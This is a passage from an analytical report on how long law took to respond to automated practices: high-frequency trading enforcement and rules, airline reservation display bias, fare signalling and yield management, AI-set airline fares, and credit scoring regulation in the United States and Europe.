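Athena Capital Research, another New York firm, used a subtler method, and the authorities took even longer to act. Nasdaq sets each stock's closing price in an auction at the end of the day. When the auction had more buyers than sellers, Athena promised to sell shares in it and bought the same shares in the ordinary market beforehand. Much of this buying came in the last two seconds before the close, which raised the market price and so the auction price at which Athena sold. When sellers outnumbered buyers, it did the reverse. Athena code-named the program Gravy. The SEC (2014) found that Athena had accounted for more than 70% of Nasdaq trading in the affected stocks during those last two seconds.

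The firm did this from June to December 2009. It settled with the SEC on 16 October 2014, nearly five years later, paying $1 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC charged it with breaching Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main American ban on securities fraud. The SEC announced the case as the "First High Frequency Trading Manipulation Case". That can only be true of the SEC's own cases, because the CFTC had settled with Coscia 15 months earlier and FINRA had fined Trillium four years earlier.

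Knight Capital's case arose from a faulty software installation, not dishonesty. A technician at the firm, a large American broker and market maker, failed to install new code on one of its eight servers. On 1 August 2012 the update reactivated an old program on that server, and the program kept sending orders because it could not tell that Knight had already filled its customers' requests. In 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million. On 16 October 2013 the SEC fined it $12 million in the first case under the Market Access Rule.

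The SEC's market access rule did not prevent Knight Capital's trading accident in August 2012, although it had applied to the firm for a year. But the rule made the case simple, because the SEC had to show only that the required controls were missing and did not have to prove intent. The SEC penalized Knight 14 months after the accident.

The authorities acted sooner against Knight and Coscia, whose cases arose under specific rules, than against Trillium and Athena, whose cases arose under older law. Four cases are too few to prove that specific rules speed up enforcement. Knight's failure was also public within minutes, while the SEC had to reconstruct Athena's scheme from trading records. The cases support a modest version of the argument that general law suffices. That law covered the conduct from the start, but the authorities took years to use it, and private litigants were no faster.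 The Congressional Research Service describes one private suit, which the city of Providence, Rhode Island, filed against several exchanges in 2014.

### Europe wrote a definition

The first well-known statute specifically on high-frequency trading was Germany's, which took effect on 15 May 2013. It required firms that used high-frequency methods to get a licence from the financial regulator even if they traded only their own money, and exchanges to charge traders who sent excessive numbers of orders. The act identifies high-frequency traders by their fast connections, lack of human intervention and number of messages sent in a day.

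The European Union adopted similar rules in MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, in May 2014. Firms must test their programs, keep records of their orders and tell regulators that they trade in this way. The law's detailed rules define a high message rate as an average of at least two messages a second in one instrument, or four a second across all instruments on a trading venue. This threshold is arbitrary, but compliance departments can apply it. MiFID II was due to apply from January 2017, but legislators postponed it by a year because the data systems were not ready. It took effect on 3 January 2018, seven years and eight months after the flash crash.

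### American proposals that failed

American officials considered most of the same ideas. A 2013 bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 2292, would have required the CFTC to define high-frequency trading and required firms to register, but it never became law. Michael Lewis's book about the traders, *Flash Boys*, renewed public attention in 2014. That June the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, announced plans to restrict destabilising trading when markets were fragile, bring unregistered traders under the rules for dealers, and tighten control of trading algorithms.

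The SEC never adopted the restriction on destabilising trading. Regulators got further with the other ideas, though in most cases not far enough.

In November 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, for futures markets. It would have required trading firms and exchanges to use risk controls, and some firms that traded only for themselves to register. Traders objected most strongly to a clause that would have let officials inspect their source code without a subpoena. The CFTC softened the proposal in 2016 and withdrew it in June 2020, replacing it with broad principles for exchanges.

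On 6 February 2024 the SEC adopted a rule that widened the definition of "dealer" to include large firms that regularly offered to buy and sell at or near the best prices, or that made their money mainly from the difference between buying and selling prices. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 21 November 2024, reasoning that Congress understood dealers to have customers. The SEC appealed in January 2025 and dropped the appeal on 20 February, under new leadership. Registration was not due until 29 April, so no firm had to register under the rule (Wink, Culhaci and Behar 2025, *SEC Withdraws Appeal of Court Decision to Vacate Its Dealer Rules*).

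In August 2023, the SEC did adopt a revised version of one narrower proposal, its 2015 plan to require more trading firms to join FINRA.

### Where the matter stands in 2026

The SEC has proposed repealing rules that helped high-frequency trading grow. The proposal, made on 11 June 2026, covers Rule 611 of Regulation NMS and a companion rule on quotes that match or cross each other, according to the release reprinted in Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Regulation NMS Rules 611 and 610(e)* (2026). Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, voted against Regulation NMS as a commissioner in 2005. The June vote was unanimous, but Gillison (2026), in *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap ‘order protection rule’*, notes that only three of the five seats were filled, all by Republicans. Gayed reports that the proposal drew some 1,200 comments and that the SEC's head of trading expects a decision in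 the first quarter of 2027.

Regulators may also lose some of their ability to monitor the market. In 2012, after the flash crash, the SEC adopted Rule 613, which ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build a consolidated audit trail, a database that tracks orders across American stock and options markets. Brokers began reporting to it only in 2020. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the rule to restructure the system's governance and funding, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The database may continue even if the rule is rescinded.

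None of these proposals would remove the Market Access Rule, the price bands or the ban on spoofing. They also would not define high-frequency trading, which still has no legal definition in the United States.

### Why the lags range from weeks to never

| Response | Time after the flash crash |
|---|---|
| Circuit breakers for individual stocks | 35 days |
| Ban on spoofing in futures | 76 days |
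| Market Access Rule adopted | 181 days |
| German act in force | 3 years |
| MiFID II applies | 7 years 8 months |
| CFTC withdraws Regulation AT | 10 years 1 month |
| Court strikes down the SEC's dealer rule | 14 years 6 months |
| American definition of high-frequency trading | None after 16 years 7 months |

Much of this spread exists because regulators had to settle different questions for each response. A circuit breaker needs price and time data, and it works the same way whoever is trading. A registration rule has to define who must register, which means distinguishing high-frequency traders from everyone else who uses algorithms. SEC staff warned that the obvious signs, such as frequent cancellations, would also catch a lot of ordinary computer-assisted trading. This fits Bennett Moses's view that a new technology raises several legal problems, each with its own timetable.

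Work on the fast responses had also begun before the crash. The SEC had published its Market Access proposal, and the spoofing ban was part of a bill that Congress was going to pass anyway. If the crash had happened a year later, Congress might not have passed the ban for years.

Who would pay also mattered to the legal response. High-frequency firms were among the victims of spoofing, and traders from Citadel, Teza and XTX Markets testified about their losses at Coscia's trial. The registration rules would have imposed costs on the firms themselves, and trade associations for hedge funds and other private funds were among those that sued over the dealer rule. Slow rulemaking also left rules vulnerable to a change of administration. Republican-led agencies abandoned Regulation AT and the dealer rule, which had both begun under Democratic administrations.

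Some of the American inaction may be deliberate. SEC staff reviewed the research in 2014 and found that firms acting mainly as market makers tended to narrow the gap between buying and selling prices and reduce volatility, while the evidence on more aggressive strategies was mixed. A regulator who accepted these findings would punish manipulation and guard against accidents but leave the practice itself alone. US regulators did roughly this, although White's 2014 plans show that the SEC wanted to go further.

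### The five dates

The adoption date is the least certain. Automated Trading Desk was already trading shares by algorithm in the late 1980s, but the business became dominant only after Regulation NMS. The best single year for adoption is 1999, when Regulation ATS took effect and two of the best-known specialist firms, Getco and Tradebot, were founded. Counting from then, the first enforcement action and the first specific rule each took about 11 years. The United States still has no statute on the practice after about 27 years, so that lag is right-censored.

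| Event | Date | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 1999 | 2007, when Regulation NMS was fully in force |
| Trigger event | 6 May 2010, the flash crash | None |
| First enforcement | 13 September 2010, FINRA against Trillium | 22 July 2013, the CFTC against Coscia, if only government agencies count |
| First specific rule | 3 November 2010, the Market Access Rule | None in the United States, if the rule must define the practice |
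| First specific statute | None in the United States by 5 December 2026 | Germany's act, signed on 7 May 2013 and in force on 15 May 2013 |

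## Airline reservation and fare systems

Every airline needed a federal licence, so regulators knew which companies they oversaw, whereas American regulators never settled who counts as a high-frequency trader. The Civil Aeronautics Board had controlled routes and fares since 1938. Congress began to lift those controls in 1978 but left the Board a general power to stop unfair or deceptive practices in the sale of air travel. An agency that already has power over an industry should be able to act sooner than one that has to ask for it, and the airline cases give some idea of how much sooner.

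In the years around deregulation, airlines used software to rank flights on travel agents' screens, to tell one another about planned fares, and to decide how many seats to sell at each price. Each practice drew a different legal response.

### Biased screens

American Airlines and IBM developed the SABRE reservation system around 1960 for the airline's own staff. According to the encyclopedia article *Sabre (travel reservation system)*, American opened it to outside travel agents in 1976. United marketed a rival system, Apollo. Agents could use either system to look up flights, fares and free seats, book a seat and print the ticket. Both airlines listed other carriers' flights too, because few agencies had more than one system and no airline flew everywhere.

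The owner of a reservation system also chose the order in which it listed flights. *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), a decision of the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, explains one method with a hypothetical example. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York at about noon. Frontier has a flight at 12:00 and United has one at 12:25. United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to Frontier's departure time, so it ranks that flight as if it left at 12:30 and lists United's flight first.

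The screen still showed the true times, so an attentive agent could spot the better flight. But each screen held only eight flights, and a penalty could push a rival's flight onto the next screen, which the agent saw only after pressing a key. Agents made about 90% of bookings from the first screen, according to the reference article *Airline Reservations*.

*Airline Competition* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, compares interested parties' estimates of how much business airline-owned reservation systems diverted. A 1983 analysis for United found that travel agencies using its Apollo system brought it 13% more revenue than agencies using another airline's system. United replied that only 6.6% was extra business, and that the rest was revenue it would have lost if the agencies had chosen a competitor's system. This reply supports the complaint, since United was assuming that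 the airline that owned an agency's system took bookings from the others.

Consultants for eleven rival airlines estimated United's profit from the extra bookings at $648.6 million for 1978 to 1990. United estimated $41.6 million for 1978 to 1984. The consultants counted 40% of the extra revenue as profit and assumed that half the benefit would continue under new rules, while United counted 10% and assumed that none would. GAO accepted that biased screens had diverted passengers but thought the data were insufficient to make its own estimate.

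### The 1984 rules

The Board had the power to stop this from the start but did not use it for years. In 1982, after many complaints from travel agents and from airlines without systems, Congress asked for an investigation. The Justice Department concluded that the owners used their systems to weaken competition, but it did not sue. The Board announced on 9 September 1983 that it was considering rules and issued them on 27 July 1984, 322 days later. They took effect that November, about eight years after SABRE reached travel agents and six years after airline deregulation.

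The rules banned biased flight rankings and discriminatory fees for listing other airlines, and required owners to share the booking data from their systems. They did not cover the one system that no airline owned, over which the Board had no authority. United argued in court that the Board could only hold a hearing for each offender and then order it to stop. The Seventh Circuit upheld the rules in July 1985. By then the Board had closed, and the Department of Transportation had taken over its powers.

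The Board could act faster because it already had the authority to ban conduct that offended antitrust principles, without a new statute or proof that anyone had broken the antitrust laws. Suing American and United under those laws was harder for rival airlines, and in 1991 a federal appeals court rejected claims by Alaska Airlines and others. But the Board's authority had not led officials to notice the problem, and six years passed before Congress asked them to look into it.

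The rules required American and United to charge every airline the same fee, and they chose high ones. Some airlines paid less than before, but GAO reported increases of as much as 264% on United's Apollo and 600% on American's SABRE. According to GAO, the Department of Transportation (1988) found that owners still earned substantial revenue from a "halo effect", the extra business that an owner gained from its relationship with the agents who used its system. A system's design could also still favor its owner, for example by making the owner's flights easier to book.

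### Europe's code

American's dispute with British Airways shows why a national rule was not enough. American sued British Airways for keeping its tickets off SABRE in Britain, and British Airways answered that SABRE favoured American's flights. They settled in July 1988, according to a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive, and American removed the bias against British Airways.

The Council of the European Communities adopted a legally binding code of conduct, Regulation 2299/89, on 24 July 1989, five years after the American rules. It required owners of reservation systems to give all airlines equal access and to offer a neutral main display, with non-stop flights first, other direct flights next and connections last. A revised regulation replaced it in 2009.

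### How the American rules lapsed

The Board had given its 1984 rules an expiry date to force a review of whether they were still needed. The Department of Transportation was slow to carry out that review. In June 1992 Congress's auditors testified that the Department had "delayed too long" in dealing with continuing problems, and they supported a bill to make it act (GAO's *Comments on 'Airline Competition Enhancement Act of 1992'* (1992)). The bill did not become law, but in September the Department renewed the rules and gave travel agents the right to use their own equipment to reach more than one system. It tightened the ban on bias in December 1997 because of evidence that United had influenced the displays of Galileo, the company that by then ran Apollo.

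A second review began in September 1997 and took more than six years, while the Department of Transportation kept postponing the rules' expiry date. As late as November 2002, it proposed to keep most of them. The Department's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) explains why it changed its mind. US airlines had sold their last stake in a reservation system in June 2003, so the systems' owners no longer had flights of their own to favour. Airlines were also selling more tickets on their own websites. Most of the rules expired on 31 January 2004, and the ban on bias expired on 31 July.

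The Department of Transportation had good reasons to repeal its rules, but the expiry date also contributed by requiring the Department to justify keeping them. When the case for the rules weakened, they ended. By contrast, Rule 611, the SEC's 2005 rule against trades at inferior prices, stays in force indefinitely unless the SEC completes a full rulemaking to remove it.

In 2016 the Department wrote a narrower rule, which is still in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). It requires airlines and ticket agents to disclose any bias in displays that combine several airlines' flights, including displays that consumers see on their phones. Display bias remained a problem after airlines stopped owning the reservation systems. American no longer owns Sabre and has sued it over the way it displays American's fares, according to Cranky Flier's *American Sues Sabre to Stop Being Biased and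 Sloppy*.

### Fare signalling

The Airline Tariff Publishing Company, now called ATPCO, collects fares from nearly every American airline and passes them to reservation systems. A group of large airlines owned it. In the late 1980s, airlines could attach footnotes to each fare with a "first ticket date", when the fare would go on sale, or a "last ticket date", when it would end. They could change or cancel either date at will.

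To see why this was useful, suppose that two invented airlines, Redwing and Bluebird, each sell 100 tickets a day on a route at $200, for revenue of $20,000. If Redwing alone raises its fare to $240 and 40 customers switch to Bluebird, Redwing's revenue falls to 60 × $240 = $14,400. If both raise the fare and each loses only five customers, each collects 95 × $240 = $22,800. Both want the increase, but neither wants to go first. The database removed the risk:

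1. On 1 March Redwing files a $240 fare with a first ticket date of 15 March. It goes on selling at $200, so it loses no customers.
2. Bluebird sees the filing in its daily report. It would also like Redwing to end a cheap fare on a second route, so it files higher fares on both routes for 15 March and gives them the same footnote code, to mark them as a package.
3. Redwing wants to keep its cheap fare. It moves its first ticket date to 22 March and files nothing on the second route.
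4. Bluebird withdraws its filing on the second route and files $240 on the first for 22 March.
5. Both fares rise on 22 March. If Bluebird had refused, Redwing would have cancelled its filing without having lost a sale.

Travel agents could not follow this exchange because their systems displayed one route at a time and did not show the footnote codes. The airlines had programs that sorted all the changes and looked for links between them.

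The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) describes an exchange from April 1989. American offered discounts on a few daily flights between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta extended them to all its flights on the route. American matched Delta but set the fares to expire within days. It also filed the same fares, with the same code and expiry date, between Dallas and Atlanta, both Delta hubs. A Delta pricing employee called this an "obvious retaliation". Delta restricted its Dallas–Chicago discount to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares early. Some travellers then paid as much as $138 more for a round trip between Dallas and Chicago.

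### The price-fixing case

The Justice Department sued eight airlines and the publishing company on 21 December 1992, after a three-year investigation. *Justice Department Files Price Fixing Suit Against Eight Airlines* (1992) alleges price agreements from at least April 1988 to May 1990. The suit relied on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which has prohibited agreements in restraint of trade since 1890 and needed no amendment to cover computer messages. Government lawyers identified more than fifty agreements on hundreds of routes.

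The Department's best-known estimate of the cost to travellers is $1.9 billion for 1988 to 1992, which the Los Angeles Times' *Six Airlines Settle Suit Over Fares* (1994) reports as an upper limit. According to an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times, Anne Bingaman, the head of the Antitrust Division, multiplied an $8 overcharge by the number of tickets sold in those years, which implies about 240 million tickets. She also said that the overcharge was $8 only in some cases, so the total is probably too high. A government economist's narrower estimate is easier to defend. He found that one agreement had cost travellers at least $11 million on 29 of the 400 routes it affected.

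United and USAir settled on the day of the complaint, and a court approved their consent decree on 1 November 1993. The other six airlines and the publishing company agreed to similar terms in March 1994, and these became final on 10 August. The airlines could no longer publish first ticket dates. They could give last ticket dates only for sales they advertised to the public, or to match another airline's. The decree also banned duplicate footnote codes, which airlines had used to link fares. None of the airlines admitted wrongdoing, and all changed their practices soon after the complaint.

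Travellers got no refunds from the government's case because the government had no power to seek them. Judging by the docket number listed by the National Association of Attorneys General, travellers had filed their own class action in Georgia in 1990, about two years before the federal suit. The airlines settled it with nearly $500 million in ticket vouchers. The judge approved the settlement in March 1993, although he doubted that the travellers would have won at trial, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993).

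Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared parts of the market that the case was more and less likely to affect. Fares fell during the investigation but rose after the settlement, while airlines sold fewer tickets in the affected markets. She concluded that the case had "at best a temporary effect" on collusion. One likely reason is that airlines found other ways to signal fare increases to each other. The editor of a fare magazine complained in 1994 that they filed increases at the weekend, when few people bought tickets, and dropped them by Monday if other airlines didn't follow.

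On 6 August 2004, four days before the ten-year decree was due to end, the Department asked the court to hold American in contempt of it, according to the docket in the Department of Justice's *U.S. v. American Airlines* (2004). The last restrictions on biased screens had lapsed six days before the filing. The Sherman Act still applies, and the Department raised fare signalling again when it went to trial to block JetBlue's purchase of Spirit Airlines. The Department's lawyers objected to "flashing", in which airlines post a fare change and quickly cancel it, according to Air Freight News.

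This case is good evidence that general law can apply to a new automated practice, but weaker evidence that it can stop one. It also shows that a regulator with existing authority may not use it. The Department of Transportation had the same power over unfair competition that the Board had used against biased screens, yet the only restriction on ticket dates came from a lawsuit. The prosecutors had to gather evidence of an agreement, and almost five years passed between the start of their investigation and the final decree, compared with about two years between Congress's request and the Board's rules.

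### Yield management

Yield management is the automated repricing of seats according to expected demand. An airline sets several fares for the same cabin, and a program decides how many seats to sell at each, revising the numbers as bookings come in. Ken Littlewood, an analyst at the British airline BOAC, published the basic rule in 1972. Suppose that discount travellers book early and pay $f_L$, while business travellers book late and pay $f_H$. The airline should hold back a *y*th seat for business travellers if

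$$f_H \times P(D_H \ge y) > f_L,$$

where $D_H$ is the number of business travellers who will want to fly. With fares of $300 and $100, the airline should hold a seat only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of selling it at the higher fare. If the chance that at least 20 business travellers will turn up is 40%, the twentieth seat is worth $120 and the program keeps it. If the chance of at least 25 is only 30%, the twenty-fifth is worth $90 and the program sells it at a discount.

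American used yield management on a large scale from January 1985, when it offered deep discounts to compete with the low-cost airline People Express while still charging business travelers higher fares. The effect on prices was large. Borenstein and Rose found in *Competition and Price Dispersion in the U.S. Airline Industry* (1991) that the fares of two passengers on the same airline and route differed on average by 36% of that airline's average ticket price. The differences were greater on routes with more competition, so monopoly does not explain them.

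No American legislature or agency has written a rule specifically against yield management, and the 1994 decree expressly allowed airlines to sell yield management services to one another. This is probably because yield management lacks the features that prompted legal action against the other two practices. It needs no agreement with a competitor, and the buyer sees the price before paying. Congress had also just decided that airlines should set their own fares. The lag is right-censored, since no rule has appeared after almost 42 years, but much of it appears to reflect a choice not to regulate.

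### AI-set fares

In July 2025, Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, told investors that AI from the company Fetcherr was setting about 3% of Delta's domestic fares and that the airline aimed to reach 20% by the end of the year. Three senators asked whether Delta would charge people according to their personal circumstances. Delta replied that it had never set individual prices from personal data and had no plans to.

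The dispute depends on the difference between dynamic pricing, in which the fare changes with demand, as it has since the 1980s, and surveillance pricing, in which the seller uses personal information to help set the price. At a House hearing on 24 June 2026, the head of the airlines' trade association, Chris Sununu, supported a ban on surveillance pricing but said that no airline does it (Maharishi 2026, *Airline Lobby Backs Ban on Surveillance Pricing*). If he is right, a ban would change little for airlines. A statute would still have to define personal information, and fares for frequent-flyer members are a hard case.

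Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, says that AI could raise profitability by 50% over several years, partly through better pricing (WBAP, *Delta’s AI Bet Could Add Billions And Lift Profitability 50%*, 2026).

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, ordered nine companies to explain whether and how they use personal data to set prices (Wenk (2026), in *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing*). Delta, United and JetBlue are among them. Airways' *FTC Demands Pricing Data From Delta, United and JetBlue* notes that the inquiry does not establish wrongdoing. The FTC can study airlines but cannot stop their unfair practices, because Congress reserved that power for aviation regulators.

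The first notable lawsuit came on 1 December 2026, when eight travellers filed a proposed class action in a federal court in Georgia (TechSpot's *Delta Air Lines sued over claims it uses AI and personal data* (2026)). They allege that Delta used AI from Fetcherr and Sabre to profile customers and show them different fares, breaking its promise that its website and app have the lowest prices. Delta denies using personal data in this way, according to Focal News' *Delta Air Lines Hit With Class Action Over AI-Driven Ticket Pricing* (2026).

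The plaintiffs probably relied on a broken promise because federal law limits the other claims they could bring. In 1978 Congress barred the states from regulating airline prices, and the Supreme Court held in 1995 that this bar blocks claims under state consumer protection statutes but lets customers sue an airline for breaking its own commitments. The bar also makes it doubtful that new state laws on personalised prices apply to air fares. Because federal authority over airlines keeps the states from acting in place of federal officials, it speeds up the legal response only when those officials use it.

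### Dates for the three practices

The adoption date for fare signalling is the date of the earliest conduct in the Justice Department's complaint. Airlines may have started signalling earlier, so the lag of four years and eight months to first enforcement is probably a minimum.

| Event | Biased screens | Fare signalling | Yield management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 1976, or 1978 if counted from deregulation | April 1988 or earlier | January 1985 |
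| Trigger event | No single event; Congress asked for an investigation in 1982 | None | July 2025, if AI-set fares are the same practice |
| First enforcement | None before the 1984 rules | 21 December 1992, the Justice Department's complaint | None by 5 December 2026 |
| First specific rule | Issued 27 July 1984, in force that November, lapsed 31 July 2004 | None; the 1994 decree bound only the parties | None by 5 December 2026 |
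| First specific statute | None in the United States; the EU code of 24 July 1989 | None in the United States | None in the United States |

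## Credit scoring

Congress addressed credit scoring, unlike yield management, in a clause written within 18 years of the practice's first commercial use. The speed was partly luck, because legislators were already dealing with discrimination by human lenders and had to decide how to treat lenders who used a formula instead.

### How a scorecard works

A credit score is a number that ranks borrowers by their estimated odds of repaying. According to *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007), early scores came from scorecards printed on cardboard. A clerk asked each applicant a fixed set of questions, looked up the points for each answer and added them up. Management chose a cutoff, and the clerk turned down anyone who scored below it.

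The points come from records of old loans. An analyst takes a sample of files, notes what the lender knew when each customer applied, and then notes how the account turned out. Somebody has to decide what makes an account "bad", and lenders disagreed about whether one missed payment was enough. The analyst then looks for answers that were more common among good borrowers than bad ones. A simple method gives each answer

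$$\text{points} = 20 \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{share of good borrowers with this answer}}{\text{share of bad borrowers with this answer}}\right),$$

so that every 20 points doubles the odds of repayment. Suppose that an invented lender has had 16 good borrowers for every bad one and starts everybody at 100 points.

| Answer | Good borrowers | Bad borrowers | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | 60% | 30% | +20 |
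| Rents | 40% | 70% | −16 |
| A year or more in current job | 80% | 60% | +8 |
| Less than a year in current job | 20% | 40% | −20 |

A renter with a new job scores 100 − 16 − 20 = 64, which means the odds of repayment are about 4.6 to 1. A renter who has kept the same job for years scores 92, or about 12 to 1. If the lender earns $50 on a good loan and loses $500 on a bad one, it breaks even at odds of 10 to 1, a score of just over 86. It therefore lends to the renter with the steady job and refuses the other. This calculation assumes that housing and job tenure are unrelated. In practice, analysts adjust the points where answers overlap.

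A lender using a scorecard can see exactly where a refused applicant lost points, which makes it easy to give reasons. But the scorecard can be based only on people the lender has lent to before. Poon writes that early scorecards mechanically reproduced the lender's previous choices while sorting people more finely, so a lender that had lent with prejudice would have had a skewed sample.

### Two starting dates

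William Fair and Earl Isaac founded their company, Fair, Isaac, in California in 1956. They wrote to fifty large lenders about scoring, and only American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis, replied. By 1958 they had installed two scorecards there, which Poon calls the first produced commercially, and by 1960 they had a system for the lender's 800 offices.

Some lenders had scored applicants before 1958 with their own systems. Spiegel's, a Chicago mail-order firm, reportedly did so in the 1950s with teams of women using punch cards and mechanical calculators. 1958 is therefore the year scoring became a product that any lender could buy. Few bought it at first, partly because computers spread slowly, according to the company history *Fair, Isaac and Company*.

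A custom card cost about $32,000 to develop and applied to one lender's customers, so the same person had different odds at different lenders. That changed when Fair, Isaac began to score the files of the credit bureaus, which collect repayment records from many lenders. *Who Is Fair Isaac?* dates the first general-purpose score, Beacon at the bureau Equifax, to 1989. By 1991 all three big American bureaus offered the company's scores, according to *Founder of FICO, William Fair ’39 brought data analysis to credit scores*, published by Fair's old school, SI Prep. Fair, Isaac scaled the scores so that a given number meant the same risk at every bureau.

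In 1995 Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which buy large numbers of home loans from American lenders, encouraged those lenders to use credit scores. A practice that had begun in small loan offices now affected who could buy a house. The law's response time could reasonably be measured from 1989, when the general-purpose score that most people mean by "credit score" was introduced, although the calculation behind it was already three decades old.

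### A law about files

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in October 1970, and it took effect in April 1971. It regulated the files of credit bureaus, which had gathered information from newspapers, court records and neighbourhood gossip. The Act let people learn what was in their files and dispute mistakes. A lender that refused an applicant because of a bureau's report had to tell them so and name the bureau.

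The Fair Credit Reporting Act did not mention credit scores because bureaus didn't sell them when it was passed. For a long time after bureaus began selling scores, borrowers could check the records behind a score but could not see the score itself. In 1996, Congress amended the Act to state that bureaus did not have to disclose scores.

### The Equal Credit Opportunity Act

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Congress rewrote it in March 1976, adding race, colour, religion, national origin, age and the receipt of public assistance. Age helps to predict repayment and a scorecard could award points for it, so Congress let lenders use age in an "empirically derived" credit system that was "demonstrably and statistically sound", as long as the system did not count old age against anyone. This clause seems to be the first American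 statutory text written for credit scoring.

The Federal Reserve filled in the details in Regulation B, its rule under the Act. BankersOnline, a website for bank compliance staff, describes the drafters' difficulty as ensuring fair treatment without undermining sound lending, at a time when scoring was still a young science. The version published in January 1977 took effect that March. A credit scoring system, in the wording still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), is one that evaluates an applicant "mechanically, based on key attributes". To count as statistically sound, a system must meet four conditions:

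- It uses data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
- Its purpose is to judge creditworthiness for legitimate business reasons.
- The developers built and validated it by accepted statistical methods.
- The lender checks it again from time to time and adjusts it if its predictions get worse.

BankersOnline's *Credit scoring systems under Reg B* explains that the standard matters only for deciding whether a system may consider age. A lender can legally use a system that fails the test, but the regulation then treats it like a loan officer's judgement. Lenders did not need an agency's approval before using a scorecard. No system could consider race, sex, religion or national origin, however good its statistics, as testimony by the Federal Reserve (2010) confirms.

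The regulation may also have helped scoring spread. Poon cites the sociologist Donncha Marron, who argues that legislators accepted scoring because it offered a way to remove subjective discrimination from lending. Lenders worried about lawsuits over their loan officers' prejudices had a reason to buy scorecards. However, cheaper computers could equally explain why scoring grew slowly before 1976 and faster afterwards.

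### Reasons for refusal

The 1976 amendments also require a lender that turns down an application, closes an account or worsens its terms to give the applicant specific reasons in writing, or explain how to get them. This applies whether the lender relied on a loan officer's judgment or a scorecard.

Regulation B requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal factors that the system actually scored. Saying only that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary gives the example of "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose even if the applicant cannot see what a car has to do with a loan. For the renter with a new job in the invented example, the reasons would be time in current job (20 points lost) and renting (16 points lost). The lender does not have to explain why these factors count against applicants.

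The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over the regulation on adverse action notices from the Federal Reserve in 2011. According to its *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their credit.

Being told why they were refused credit also helped people to sue. A white woman who lived in a mostly Black part of Atlanta sued Amoco, an oil company that issued its own credit cards. Its scoring system used ZIP codes, and its refusal letter mentioned the company's credit experience in her area. She argued that this worked against Black neighbourhoods, but in 1980 a federal court in Georgia ruled that her statistics did not prove it. The same year, Amoco settled a federal government case over its use of ZIP codes. The government's case appears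 to be the first official action over a scoring system, 22 years after the first commercial scorecards.

Her argument depended on the "effects test", a doctrine from employment law. Under this test, a lender can break the law without intending to discriminate if it uses a neutral-looking factor that disproportionately harms a protected group and cannot justify using it. The Federal Reserve adopted the test in its 1977 rule, relying on congressional reports, and a later official comment confirmed that it could apply to factors in a scoring system.

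### Scores that borrowers can see

Around 2000, home buyers and consumer groups found out about scores and campaigned for access to them. The Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act, signed on 4 December 2003, amended the 1970 Act. From December 2004, 15 years after the first general-purpose score, people could buy their score from a bureau, along with the main factors that had lowered it, and mortgage lenders had to give applicants the score for free.

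By then, lenders were increasingly using scores to charge weak applicants a higher interest rate instead of refusing them. Lenders did not have to give reasons to applicants who accepted these loans, because they had not been refused. The 2003 Act required a notice for these borrowers too, but left the details to the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission. They issued the rule in January 2010, and it took effect on 1 January 2011, seven years after the statute.

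Much of the difficulty was in defining which customers pay more because of a score. One permitted method is for a lender to find the score that about 40% of its customers exceed and notify everyone below it. Lenders can also avoid the calculation by telling every applicant their score. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then required lenders to include the score in these notices and in refusals based on a score.

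A refused applicant may therefore get two sets of reasons, one for the bureau's score and one for the lender's decision, which could depend on income or the size of the loan. According to the CFPB's circular, explaining the score does not satisfy the lender's duty to explain its decision.

A later rule for mortgage lending covers the scores themselves. Under a 2018 statute, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac must validate and approve any credit score model that they require. The eCFR lists four phases for this process, from soliciting applications to a business assessment.

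### Europe: an early law and a late ruling

European law instead restricted automated decisions in general. Fair, Isaac installed its first scoring system at a European bank in 1977, according to SI Prep. On 6 January 1978 France passed a data protection law under which no private or administrative decision that judged a person's behaviour could rest solely on an automated profile. The 1995 EU data protection directive gave people throughout the Union a similar right, and listed creditworthiness as one of the things a computer might evaluate. It allowed automated decisions on contracts if customers got what they had asked for or had some way to put their case.

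Article 22 of the GDPR replaced the directive's version in May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent.

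None of this settled whether a credit bureau that only supplies a score is making a decision. The dispute that did so concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, and a woman whom the court papers call OQ. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judgment of the EU's highest court, sets out what happened:

1. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries that she thought were wrong.
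2. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It kept the factors and their weights secret as trade secrets, and added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.
3. She complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse on 18 October 2018. It rejected the complaint on 3 June 2020.
4. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU's court in October 2021.

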